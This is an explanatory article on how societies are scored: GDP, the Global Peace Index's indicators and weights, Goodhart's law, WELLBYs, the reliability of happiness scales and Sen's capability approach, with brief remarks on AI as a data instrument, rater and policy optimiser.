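# Scoring human societies with AI: choosing, measuring and optimising metrics of success

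## What a score of a society is, and where AI comes in

A score of a society is a number that stands for how well a country or other large community is doing. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Economists designed GDP to measure output, and only later did people use it to judge how well a country is doing overall. Other scores cover health, happiness, corruption or democracy. The *Global Peace Index 2026* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026) ranks 163 countries by peacefulness, with Iceland first and Russia last.

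All of these numbers depend on a decision about what "well" means. People have argued over that decision for as long as they have collected social statistics. According to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, movements for social indicators often begin with extreme optimism about guiding society rationally, and practitioners can become too pessimistic later, when social change does not seem to follow. Some AI systems now gather the data, some assign the scores, and a few, so far mostly in simulations, choose policies that raise a score.

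### From construct to target

Suppose parents want to know whether a school is good. "A good school" is a *construct*, the thing they want to measure, as distinct from any number that stands for it. Someone then has to *operationalise* the construct, which means stating exactly which observations will count as its measure and how they will be processed. An education ministry might choose the share of eleven-year-olds who pass a national test in reading and mathematics each May. That share is an *indicator*, an observed quantity that serves as evidence about the construct. *Lessons Learned* describes an indicator in this technical sense as a "proxy or metaphor" for something that nobody can measure directly.

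The pass rate leaves out a good deal, such as bullying, and it partly reflects how well-off the parents are. So the ministry adds attendance. To get a single number for each school, it builds a *composite index* by putting both indicators on a common scale, multiplying each by a *weight* (a number that sets how much that indicator counts relative to the other) and adding the results.

Suppose school A gets 80 out of 100 for tests and 60 for attendance, while school B gets 60 and 90. If tests carry three quarters of the weight, A scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75 and B scores 67.5. With equal weights, A scores 70 and B scores 75, so B now ranks higher even though neither school has changed.

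Most country scores are built the same way. *Composite Indicator(s)*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that in their simplest and most frequent form they are averages of country values on a common scale, with weights that reflect a judgement of importance or are derived from the data. The peace index follows this method. The Institute defines peace as the absence of violence or the fear of violence, scores 23 indicators of it, such as the homicide rate, from 1 to 5, and computes a weighted average. A publisher who distrusts the averaging can instead print the indicators side by side, as a *dashboard*, and let readers weigh them.

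A measure becomes a *target* when somebody attaches rewards or penalties to it. If the head teacher's job depends on the pass rate, she has reason to move hours from music to mathematics, drill pupils on old papers and concentrate on the children just below the pass mark. Only some of this is good teaching, but all of it raises the pass rate, so an outsider cannot tell from the rate alone how much the school has improved.

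This happened in Texarkana, in the United States, around 1970. Private contractors there gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Their reading of the agreement is hard to fault, because the agreement used the indicator in place of the construct.

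### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once it becomes a target.

The name comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised on policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985 (*Whither Now?*, 1997). In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart described the experience of running it as troublesome and at times unhappy (*Problems of Monetary Management*, 1984). Central banks in those years wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them steered by the amount of money in the economy. This was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the one that had until then had the steadiest relationship with national income and so with inflation.

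By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the aggregates that the central banks had picked as targets. He wrote about this in *Goodhart's law*, a short reference entry that a central banking blog reposted in 2018. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control it.

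Goodhart says he meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation rather than a theory. He explains that people under a target usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities who set the target also want to announce a success, so they may go easy on manipulation when they notice it. People often leave out the authorities' incentive when they retell the law, but it matters for country scores because the government being judged frequently supplies the data. The version that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart (2006) examined whether the law helps to explain the euro area's inflation record.

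Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's remark. When a central bank's money target fails, the bank loses a gauge, but in Texarkana, one of Campbell's own cases, the test lost its value as a gauge and the teaching also got worse.

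Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his better anecdotes, people distrusted Chicago's vote totals but trusted its census figures, even though the votes were counted with elaborate precautions and the census with few. Campbell thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, so few people had bothered to corrupt it. By this reasoning, how far one can trust a figure depends partly on what other people stand to gain from it, and a measure may have stayed accurate for a long time because nothing depended on it. Goodhart and Campbell described a tendency, but neither offered a way to calculate in advance how much a given measure would be distorted. Theorists have since divided Goodhart's law into variants and proved theorems about some of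 them.

### Instrument, rater, optimiser

AI can enter this chain at three places, and it helps to keep them apart because the errors differ.

An AI system works as an *instrument* when it turns raw material, such as satellite images or newspaper text, into data. Among the uses of AI for accountability, the Institute for Economics & Peace lists the work of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which used satellite imagery to track 19,500 deported Ukrainian children to 210 Russian and Belarusian facilities. An instrument can miscount, but there is a correct count of what was on the ground, and with enough effort someone can check a sample.

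An AI system acts as a *rater* when it assigns the score itself. In the 2026 peace index, a language model with web search grades one of the 23 indicators, the intensity of internal conflict in each country. Human specialists have long done this kind of work and still do in the same index, where analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, grade political instability and relations with neighbouring countries. Statisticians call the result *expert-coded data*. A rater's mistakes are harder to catch than an instrument's. Critics can't visit a country to check whether its internal conflict belongs at one level of a scale or the next, so they mostly have to compare one rater with another, and two raters who read the same newspapers may make the same mistakes.

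An *optimiser* chooses actions because they raise the score. It can be a ministry that rewrites a regulation to climb a ranking, or it can be an AI program. The AI Economist, published in 2020 by researchers at the software company Salesforce, is a simulated economy in which a program learns by trial and error to set tax rates that raise a score. The score is productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. AI increases the danger that Goodhart and Campbell described, because a program that tries millions of policies is more likely to find any exploitable error in the score than a finance minister who tries two or three in a career.

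One project may combine the roles. A government could technically use one model to read satellite images, a second to grade the country and a third to propose a budget that would raise the grade. An error by the first model would then affect the grade and, through it, the budget, perhaps without anyone checking.

### Welfare metrics and system metrics

Scores also differ in what they measure. *Welfare metrics* describe how people's lives go, including how long they live, what they can afford and whether they are content. *System metrics* describe how the society functions as a whole. The most common are coherence (roughly, how well the parts of a society hold together), resilience (how well it absorbs a shock and recovers) and cooperation (how much people work together when each would gain by holding back).

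The peace index contains both sorts. One of its indicators is the share of people in a Gallup survey who do not feel safe walking alone at night where they live, which adds up facts about individual lives. The indicator of political instability includes a judgement on how clear and accepted the rules are for handing power from one government to the next. That is a fact about arrangements among people, which no survey of individual lives would measure directly.

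A society can do well on welfare and badly as a system because many of the things that make it robust require spending now and bring benefits only later, if at all. Spare hospital beds are a waste in every year without an epidemic. If a government stops maintaining the power grid and hands out the savings, its citizens will be better off for a while, and welfare metrics for those years will include the gain but not the risk. In the United States the instability indicator worsened by 38.5 per cent in a single year, its largest movement since the index began. A rich country can have a year like that without any fall in income per head.

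A society can also score well when life in it is bad. A police state can look coherent, with few demonstrations and one official opinion, while its people live in fear. Cooperation doesn't guarantee a good society either, since a cartel depends on it as much as a lifeboat crew does. Equatorial Guinea, an oil-producing autocracy with widespread poverty, ranks 38th in the 2026 peace index, one place above the United Kingdom and two above Sweden. That rank may fairly reflect how much violence the index detected there, but it is little evidence of whether life in the country is good.

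The Institute also distinguishes between two kinds of peace. Its index measures "negative peace", the absence of violence or fear of violence. It reserves the term "Positive Peace" for the attitudes, institutions and structures that create and sustain a peaceful society, so Positive Peace is a system construct.

Reasonable people disagree about whether system metrics matter in their own right. Some value resilience only because it helps people fare better in the next crisis. On that view, a resilience score is a proxy for future welfare and is subject to Goodhart's law like any other proxy. Others value a society that holds together, or governs itself, for its own sake. Data can't settle this disagreement, which affects how much weight a system metric should get when it conflicts with a welfare metric.

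### Four countries for comparison

Norway, Malaysia, the United States and China are good standing test cases for any such score. Most international datasets cover all four, so missing data seldom spoils the comparison. They also differ in income, militarisation and political system, and countries that are alike in one respect can differ in another. Norway and the United States are both rich democracies, yet they stand 101 places apart in the peace index. Malaysia and China are much poorer per head, yet both rank above the United States. The last two columns of the table come from the Institute for Economics & Peace, whose militarisation scale runs from 1 (most peaceful) to 5 (least peaceful).

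| Country | Income per head | Political system | Militarisation, 2026 | Peace index rank, of 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Very high | Parliamentary democracy | 2.689 | 33 |
| Malaysia | Middle | Federal monarchy with an elected parliament | 1.204 | 12 |
| United States | Very high | Presidential democracy | 3.090 | 134 |
| China | Middle | One-party state | 2.038 | 118 |

Norway has the best score in the world for societal safety and security but the eighth-worst for militarisation. Malaysia has the second-best score for militarisation, after Iceland, but ranks 47th on safety. On these figures Norway is more militarised than China, although China has nuclear weapons and Norway has none. This is probably partly because the index divides arms imports, arms exports and military personnel by population, which worsens the score of a country of under six million people and improves that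 of a country of 1.4 billion. Dividing by population is defensible if the aim is to measure how large a place weapons and soldiers have in the life of a society, but it is the wrong choice for a neighbour who wants to know how much force could come over the border.

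## How GDP and the Global Peace Index are computed

Dividing arms by population is one of dozens of choices made in computing the Global Peace Index. GDP also depends on such choices, but people argue about them less because they are older and most countries share them.

### What goes into GDP

GDP is the total that buyers spend on a country's final output in a year. Economists write it as

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

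C is household spending. I is investment, mostly spending on things that will help production for years, such as machines and buildings. G is government spending on services such as schools and courts, excluding pensions and benefits, which only move money from one person to another. X is exports and M is imports. The formula subtracts imports because the other terms already include them. When a Norwegian family orders a $500 phone from China, C and M both rise by $500 and Norway's GDP does not change. GDP counts only final goods and services because the price of a loaf, for example, already covers the baker's flour, so adding the flour separately would count it twice.

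Bread, haircuts and bridges have no common physical unit, so statisticians add them up at market prices. GDP therefore works like a composite index in which the prices are the weights. If a haircut costs $30 and a loaf $3, one extra haircut raises GDP as much as ten extra loaves. When statisticians measure growth, they remove price changes so that inflation isn't counted as extra output.

These weights are appealing largely because no committee has to choose them. The usual defence is that prices in a competitive market reflect how much people value one thing against another. The economist Joseph Stiglitz calls this assumption "profoundly problematic" in Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters*. Demand depends on money as well as need, so the wants of the rich count for more. Prices also depend on scarcity, which is why tap water is cheap although nobody can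 live without it. The international rules don't correct for either problem. They value things at what they sell for, or could sell for, and according to the United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023), a monopolist's price is as acceptable as a competitive one.

A state school's teaching has no market price, so statisticians usually value it by adding up what the school costs to run. If those costs double, the school's contribution to GDP in money terms also doubles, whether or not the pupils learn more.

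### What GDP leaves out

Unpaid work is probably the largest omission. A father who looks after his own children adds nothing to GDP, but if he takes a job and pays a nursery, both his wage and the fee count. Some of the distinctions are odd. Harper (2025) notes in *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability* that the newest rules include guidance on counting the electricity a household generates for its own use. The dinner someone cooks with that electricity is still excluded.

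GDP also leaves out leisure. If a country moves to a four-day week and produces 5 per cent less, GDP falls by 5 per cent and does not count the extra free day. GDP also does not show who receives the income. American output recovered after the 2008 financial crisis, but Stiglitz reports in Scientific American that 91 per cent of the income gains between 2009 and 2012 went to the richest 1 per cent.

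When a country extracts and sells oil, GDP counts the sale as output and subtracts nothing for the depleted reserves. By contrast, GDP understates the benefit of free digital services. People pay nothing for an online search, so it adds nothing to household spending, and advertisers' payments count only as a cost included in the price of what they sell. When families use a free online encyclopedia instead of buying a printed one, measured spending falls even though they have more to read.

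GDP also includes spending that people would rather not need. Stiglitz gives the example of addictive opioids, which raised American GDP through both their sales and their victims' medical bills. His other example is rebuilding after hurricanes.

Simon Kuznets, the economist whom the US Department of Commerce asked to measure national income during the Great Depression, knew most of this at the start. In his 1934 report to Congress, quoted in IPSP (2026), he cautioned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". According to Stiglitz, he also disliked that the total included armaments, which he thought harmful, and financial speculation, which he thought useless.

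### The 2025 revision

Countries compile GDP under a shared set of rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a resolution of its Economic and Social Council, recommends a new edition to member states, the first since 2008. Adoption is voluntary, and Harper, who managed the revision, gives 2029–30 as the target date.

The most important change concerns net domestic product (NDP). Under the new rules,

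NDP = GDP − wear and tear on machines and buildings − depletion of natural resources

Suppose a country has a GDP of 100. Its equipment loses 15 in value through wear and it uses up oil worth 8, so its NDP is 77. The next year it pumps oil much faster. GDP rises to 106, wear stays at 15 and depletion doubles to 16, so NDP falls to 75. GDP has grown by 6 per cent, but NDP has shrunk by almost 3 per cent. The United Nations report names NDP as the conceptually preferred measure of growth, to be used alongside GDP.

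Depletion is hard to value and has been politically awkward. Stiglitz recalls that when he advised President Clinton in the 1990s, his council began work on a "green" GDP with the Department of Commerce, and members of Congress from coal states threatened to cut funding until the work stopped. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) presented experimental estimates that subtract the operating surplus of the extractive industry, roughly its profits, as a stand-in for depletion. This is crude because a rise in the oil price increases those profits even if no more oil is extracted.

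Under the revision, statisticians will also count data that a firm collects for its own production as an asset, valued at what it cost to produce. They will count artificial intelligence as a kind of software. When a country adopts the rule on data, its measured GDP will probably go up a little without anyone being better off. Statistical offices should also break down household income and wealth by tenths of the population, with separate figures for the top 5 and 1 per cent where possible. Unpaid household work stays outside GDP, in supplementary accounts that countries can choose to compile.

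### The case for GDP

Despite these gaps, GDP has several advantages that few rival scores share. It is measured in money, so a finance minister can compare it directly with taxes and debts. Most large economies publish it within weeks of the end of each quarter, whereas the homicide figures in the 2026 Global Peace Index are from 2024. Countries also follow common accounting rules, so outsiders can compare their figures and check one part of a country's accounts against another. These checks make falsification harder, though some governments have managed it.

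A draft chapter of the new rulebook makes a similar case. In it, the United Nations writes that the accounts have established "credible, comparable and authoritative measures" of economic activity for all countries, and that the people who compile GDP routinely warn against using it as a measure of well-being. Income does matter for well-being, and IPSP calls household income a major component of household welfare. This may be why few official bodies want to abolish GDP. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes a 2026 report by a UN expert group that wants governments to publish a dashboard alongside GDP. The reasonable objection is to using GDP to judge a whole society, which Kuznets said it was unfit to do.

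### The 23 indicators of the Global Peace Index

Because peace has no market price, a panel of experts chose the weights for the Global Peace Index in 2007, giving each indicator 1 to 5 points for importance. The panel has reviewed the weights before every edition. The table shows each indicator's current weight and share of the total, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace.

| Indicator | What it records | Weight | Share of total |
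|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal peace** | | | **60%** |
| Intensity of internal conflict | Grade from a language model | 5 | 6.3% |
| Deaths from internal conflict | Deaths in organised conflict at home | 5 | 6.3% |
| Homicide rate | Homicides per 100,000 people | 4 | 5.0% |
| Violent crime | Share of people assaulted or mugged in the past year | 4 | 5.0% |
| Political instability | Grade from analysts | 4 | 5.0% |
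| Political terror | State killings, torture and political imprisonment | 4 | 5.0% |
| Perceptions of criminality | Share who feel unsafe walking alone at night | 3 | 3.8% |
| Police rate | Police per 100,000 people | 3 | 3.8% |
| Incarceration rate | Prisoners per 100,000 people | 3 | 3.8% |
| Access to small arms | Civilian firearms per 100 people | 3 | 3.8% |
| Violent demonstrations | Number and severity | 3 | 3.8% |
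| Internal conflicts fought | Number and length over five years | 2.56 | 3.2% |
| Weapons imports | Volume per 100,000 people | 2 | 2.5% |
| Terrorism impact | Attacks, deaths, injuries and damage | 2 | 2.5% |
| **External peace** | | | **40%** |
| Neighbouring countries relations | Grade from analysts | 5 | 7.1% |
| Deaths from external conflict | Deaths in organised conflict abroad | 5 | 7.1% |
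| Refugees and displaced people | Share of the population driven from home | 4 | 5.7% |
| Nuclear and heavy weapons | Destructive capability of the arsenal | 3 | 4.2% |
| Weapons exports | Volume per 100,000 people | 3 | 4.2% |
| External conflicts fought | Number, length and role over five years | 2.28 | 3.2% |
| Military expenditure | Share of GDP | 2 | 2.8% |
| Armed services personnel | Soldiers per 100,000 people | 2 | 2.8% |
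| UN peacekeeping funding | Share of dues unpaid | 2 | 2.8% |

The Institute averages the internal and external indicators separately, then combines the two averages in the ratio 60 to 40. The panel wanted internal peace to count for more, on the theory that a country at peace with itself is less likely to fight abroad. But the 60/40 split gives internal peace slightly less weight than a plain weighted average of all 23 indicators would. The internal weights add up to 47.56 and the external ones to 28.28, so internal peace would have received nearly 63 per cent. The ranking depends on choices like this one, although the Institute calculates that about 70 per cent of comparisons between two countries come out the same whatever weights one gives to its three broad domains.

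### From a military budget to a peace score

On the index's 1 to 5 scale, a country that spends nothing on its military scores 1 and a country that spends 8.37 per cent of its GDP or more scores 5. In between, the formula is

score = 1 + 4 × (spending as a percentage of GDP ÷ 8.37)

A government that spends 2 per cent of GDP on its military therefore scores 1.96. Military spending has 2 of the 28.28 weighting points for external peace, which makes up 40 per cent of the total, so its weight in the total is 0.4 × 2 ÷ 28.28, or 2.83 per cent. The score of 1.96 therefore adds 1.96 × 0.0283, or about 0.055, to the country's total.

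Now suppose the government raises spending to 3.5 per cent, the level NATO members have agreed to reach by 2035 for core defence. The score becomes 2.67 and the contribution 0.076, so the total worsens by 0.02. If everything else stayed the same, a country with Norway's 2026 total would fall one place in the ranking. Because the index has 23 indicators, even a very large change in one usually has little effect on the total.

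Ukraine spent 40 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces in 2025 and scores 5, the same as a country that spends 8.37 per cent. Such a ceiling is sensible, because if 40 per cent marked the top of the scale, nearly every other country would score close to 1. However, any increase in spending beyond the ceiling has no effect on the score.

Two indicators can still matter when they move together. In the 2026 edition, China's total score worsened by 0.118 and the country fell 11 places. According to the Institute, the share of people in China who feel unsafe walking alone rose from 6 to 26 per cent, and the share who had suffered violent crime from 6 to 23 per cent. At the published weights, these two changes in survey answers account for roughly three quarters of China's decline. Crime seldom changes that fast in a country of 1.4 billion people, so a change in how the data were gathered or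 estimated seems at least as likely as a real rise in crime.

### What "peace" means in the index

In the 2026 edition the average country became 0.7 per cent less peaceful, the twelfth annual decline in a row. Scores ran from 1.161 for Iceland to 3.367 for Russia. Most of the data stop at the end of 2025, so the ranking mostly leaves out the Iran war that began in February 2026.

The index penalises the means of violence as well as violence itself, so prisoners, police officers and arms exports all count against a country. If a government prevents burglaries by hiring more police, the country's score on the police indicator gets worse, and its other scores may not improve because burglary isn't one of the 23 indicators. A country with nuclear weapons automatically gets a 5 for heavy weapons, even if those weapons have deterred wars. The spending formula also doesn't distinguish between an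 invader's army and the army resisting it.

Counting soldiers and prisons against a country is defensible, because they can be signs of danger or fear. A society that needs few of them is plausibly more peaceful than one that stays quiet because it has many. The Institute also takes some account of why a country uses force. If a country fights abroad under a relevant UN Security Council resolution, the Institute reduces its score for that conflict to a quarter.

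Some indicators change for reasons that have little to do with peacefulness. The largest average improvement in 2026 was in UN peacekeeping funding, on which a country scores well if it pays its dues. The Institute notes that the UN ran fewer peacekeeping operations and asked for less money, which made the dues easier to pay. It adds that disagreement among the United States, Russia and China had made new missions harder to approve.

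### El Salvador: fewer murders, more prisoners

El Salvador had more than 100 homicides per 100,000 people in 2015, one of the highest rates in the world. The official rate had already dropped to about 18 by 2021. In March 2022 the government declared a state of exception against the gangs, and by January 2025 it had detained more than 84,000 people. The official homicide rate fell to about 8 in 2022 and 2.4 in 2023, and the government now claims 1.9. The share of people who feel unsafe walking alone fell from 70 per cent in 2017 to under 10 per cent.

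The 84,000 detainees amount to roughly 1,400 per 100,000 people in a country of about six million, although the government has released some of them. The Institute notes serious concerns about mass detention, unfair procedures and deaths in custody. The indicators for homicide and imprisonment have moved in opposite directions, and their weights determine how much extra imprisonment a fall in homicides can offset. If the Institute scores evenly within its published bands, a country that cuts homicides from 6 to 2 per 100,000 can imprison about 170 more people per 100,000 before its total gets worse, or about 42 more prisoners for each homicide prevented. The panel probably did not have this ratio in mind when it gave homicide 4 points and imprisonment 3.

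El Salvador already had the worst possible imprisonment score on the 2026 scale before its emergency began, so tens of thousands of further detentions did not change it. The score reaches its maximum of 5 at about 506 prisoners per 100,000 people, and the country probably already held about 600. Meanwhile, the fall in homicides and in fear of crime since 2017 improved its total score by at least 0.26. Other indicators may register some of the repression, particularly political terror, which covers detention without trial, and El Salvador still ranks only 121st, with a score of 2.264. But a government that looked only at imprisonment, homicides and fear of crime would see no penalty for mass imprisonment.

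### The Positive Peace Index

The same institute uses the term Positive Peace for what keeps a society peaceful, and scores it in a separate Positive Peace Index. The index covers eight areas, including well-functioning government, low corruption, the free flow of information and a fair distribution of resources. Counts of deaths and weapons are part of the Global Peace Index instead.

The difference matters most where a government keeps order by force. Afghanistan's score for political instability improved by 10 per cent in 2026. The Institute attributes this largely to the Taliban's tighter control, under which there is no organised opposition and large-scale unrest has become less likely. In Tunisia all 23 indicators improved or held steady, although the authorities were reportedly holding more than 50 people on political grounds as of January 2025. Suppressing dissent should lower a country's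 score on an index of Positive Peace, because information flows less freely and people lose rights.

The Institute presents Positive Peace as a cause of lasting peace and warns that global peacefulness will probably keep falling without investment in it. This causal claim is harder to establish than a homicide rate because the eight areas read much like a description of a prosperous democracy. When high-scoring countries are peaceful, it is hard to tell how much is due to their institutions and how much to their wealth.

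### The comparison countries

The table shows GDP per person and peace scores for the four comparison countries. The GDP figures are approximate 2024 values at market exchange rates. They overstate the gap in what people can buy, because many things cost less in Malaysia and China.

| Country | GDP per person (US$) | Peace score, 2026 | Peace rank, of 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 87,000 | 1.688 | 33 |
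| Malaysia | 12,000 | 1.513 | 12 |
| United States | 86,000 | 2.535 | 134 |
| China | 13,000 | 2.231 | 118 |

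## Measures of welfare

Neither GDP nor the Global Peace Index measures how people's lives go overall. Researchers have mostly tried to measure that in one of two ways. Some ask people to rate their own lives. Others decide in advance what a person should be able to do or be, such as read or be well fed, and count how many people fall short.

### One question, from 0 to 10

The best-known international ratings come from the World Poll of Gallup, an American polling company. Its interviewers ask people to picture a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say where they stand. Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 people per country each year, and the annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer over three years. In the 2026 edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026)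 ranks 147 countries, from Finland at 7.764 to Afghanistan at 1.446.

Helliwell and colleagues use six factors, including income, health and corruption, only to explain the scores afterwards. Many readers mistakenly believe that the ranking combines such factors. Helliwell and colleagues argue that any index would reflect the researchers' opinions about what to include, and that it is better to let each respondent judge.

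| Country | Average answer, 2023–25 | Rank, of 147 | 95% range for the rank | GDP per person (US$) | Peace rank, of 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 7.242 | 6 | 5–8 | 87,000 | 33 |
| United States | 6.816 | 23 | 12–30 | 86,000 | 134 |
| China | 6.074 | 65 | 61–80 | 13,000 | 118 |
| Malaysia | 6.005 | 71 | 55–78 | 12,000 | 12 |

The four comparison countries rank in the same order for average life rating as for GDP per person, but the gaps between them are different. Norwegians are barely richer than Americans, yet they rate their lives 0.43 points higher. That is more than half the gap between the United States and China, where incomes differ more than sixfold. China's and Malaysia's ratings are too close to rank with any confidence. The order on the peace index is very different. Malaysia, which has the lowest life rating of the four, is the most peaceful, and the United States,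 which has the second highest, is the least peaceful. Costa Rica ranks fourth in the world for life rating despite having about a fifth of American GDP per person.

Some of the resemblance to GDP may come from the wording. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson et al., 2024) reports a British experiment in which the ladder image made people think more about money and status than other phrasings did.

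A national average can stay high while a small minority lives very badly. El Salvador ranks 37th for life satisfaction, above Italy and Spain, although it is 121st in the peace index. Its people have good reason to be pleased about the fall in murders. But Gallup does not interview prisoners, so the poll misses those who have suffered most from the crackdown. Even if all 84,000 detainees had been included and had answered 0, the national average would have dropped by only about a tenth of a point.

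### The WELLBY

Economists have turned these ratings into a unit for comparing policies. A *WELLBY*, short for "wellbeing-adjusted life year", is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The British Treasury adopted the unit in its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021), using a plainer question about how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays. The guidance suggested valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

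Suppose a government has £20 million and two proposals for spending it. A therapy programme would treat 10,000 people with depression and raise their life satisfaction by 0.7 points for two years. A bypass would divert traffic away from 200,000 people and raise their life satisfaction by 0.02 points for ten years. These effects are invented but plausible.

Therapy: 10,000 × 0.7 × 2 = 14,000 WELLBYs

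Bypass: 200,000 × 0.02 × 10 = 40,000 WELLBYs

The bypass comes out well ahead, although both are worth many times their cost at the Treasury's price. The choice between them depends on the figure of 0.02. If the true effect were 0.005, the bypass would yield 10,000 WELLBYs and therapy would be the better choice. It would be hard to distinguish these two effects with a survey, because even with 10,000 people interviewed before the bypass opened and another 10,000 afterwards, the margin of error would be about 0.055 points either way. The unit works much better for policies with large effects on identifiable people than for those that change many lives slightly.

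Valuing policies that save lives requires a further assumption about which score is equivalent to being dead. If that score is 0, an extra year of life at 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs. If it is 2, the same year is worth 5, and an extra year at 1 counts as a loss.

The arithmetic also gives every point equal weight, so moving one person from 2 to 3 counts the same as moving another from 7 to 8. This is the assumption economists have criticised most strongly.

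### Whether the answers can be averaged

Answers on a 0 to 10 scale are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank states without fixing the distance between them. Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that this undermines most comparisons of average happiness.

Suppose two villages of ten people each rate their happiness. Everyone in the first answers 6. In the second, six people answer 4 and four answer 7, so the average is 5.2 and the first village looks happier. But if the step from 6 to 7 is really four times as large as each step below it, a 7 should count as 10. The second village then averages 6.4 and ranks above the first, although nobody has changed an answer.

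If one group's answers are better at every point on the scale, no stretching of the steps can reverse the order of the averages. Bond and Lang replied that this isn't enough, because people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. In each of nine prominent areas of happiness research, they found that they could reverse the standard results with transformations of the scale that they considered plausible. They also tested the hypothesis that different groups use the scale in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

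Several researchers have replied with data or other statistics. Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. In the example the medians are 6 and 4, so the first village ranks higher. But medians don't show how much the four happier people gain, which a government adding up WELLBYs would want to know.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people for years in three countries and found that lower ratings predicted leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. The relationship was fairly close to a straight line. If the step from 6 to 7 were four times the size of the others, one would expect the line to bend there. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used response times, on the theory that people hesitate longer when they are near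 the border between two answers. Their evidence went against the usual statistical assumptions in some cases but mostly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn from them.

These replies make extreme distortions of the scale unlikely, though they do not prove that the steps are equal. They give less support to comparisons between countries, because a Norwegian and a Malaysian who both answer 7 may mean different things by it. Finland would rank above Afghanistan under almost any plausible reading of the scale, but a difference of a few tenths between two countries is much less reliable, even when the samples are large.

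### What people choose

Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) asked survey respondents to make hypothetical choices, such as between a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. They also asked which option would make respondents more satisfied with their lives. The two answers usually agreed. When they differed, respondents had usually chosen the higher income but expected the other option to make them more satisfied.

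These respondents chose the money even though they predicted that they would be less satisfied, so if they overrated money, it wasn't through a simple error of prediction. Some may have been describing a weakness they would regret. Others probably cared about something that the satisfaction question doesn't measure. The 2012 study found that people's choices also reflected their families' happiness, control over their lives, social status and sense of purpose.

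A defender of the WELLBY can answer part of this objection. If a mother takes a dull, well-paid job for her children's sake, a national total includes the children's satisfaction as well as hers. Status comes partly at other people's expense, so it may be right to leave it out. Leaving out purpose and control is harder to defend, because people may reasonably want them for their own sake.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019) argue in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* that a survey question that gives too little weight to some part of life can be a good proxy for welfare until a government makes it a target. If people's life satisfaction ratings give too little weight to the future or to foreigners, a government that maximises them may spend too little on education or foreign aid. This can happen without cheating or intent, because a government with a limited budget will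 favour whatever raises the ratings most cheaply. The economists still want governments to collect the data to complement economic indicators.

### Adaptation

People also get used to hardship. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, even though widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen argued that the widows had learned to expect little and to regard their condition as normal. A government that relied on such answers would conclude that the widows needed no help.

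Later studies suggest that adaptation has limits. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany and found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. Afghanistan's average of 1.446 also shows that people in terrible conditions often report that their lives are bad. But Sen was writing about people who had never had much, unlike the people in Germany who became poor and could remember being better off.

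Even perfect data would not fully settle this dispute. If a woman with no schooling and no say in her marriage is truly content, those who equate welfare with satisfaction must conclude that her welfare is high, whereas Sen thought that she was still deprived.

### The capability approach

Sen proposed judging a life by what the person is able to do and be. He used the term *functionings* for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A person's *capability* is the range of functionings open to her. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but the person who fasts could have eaten more. Income is an imperfect guide to capability, because people need different amounts of it to reach the same functioning. A wheelchair user may need far more money than her neighbour to get to work.

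The capability approach is hard to turn into a measure. A survey can record whether a child goes to school, but it can't easily record what else the family could have chosen. Most measures therefore count functionings and treat them as evidence of capability, which is reasonable for schooling or nutrition because few people go without them by choice. Someone must also decide which capabilities to include. Sen declined to fix one list for all societies and left the selection to public discussion, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities. The best-known index inspired by Sen's work, the United Nations' Human Development Index, combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

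### Counting deprivations in one household

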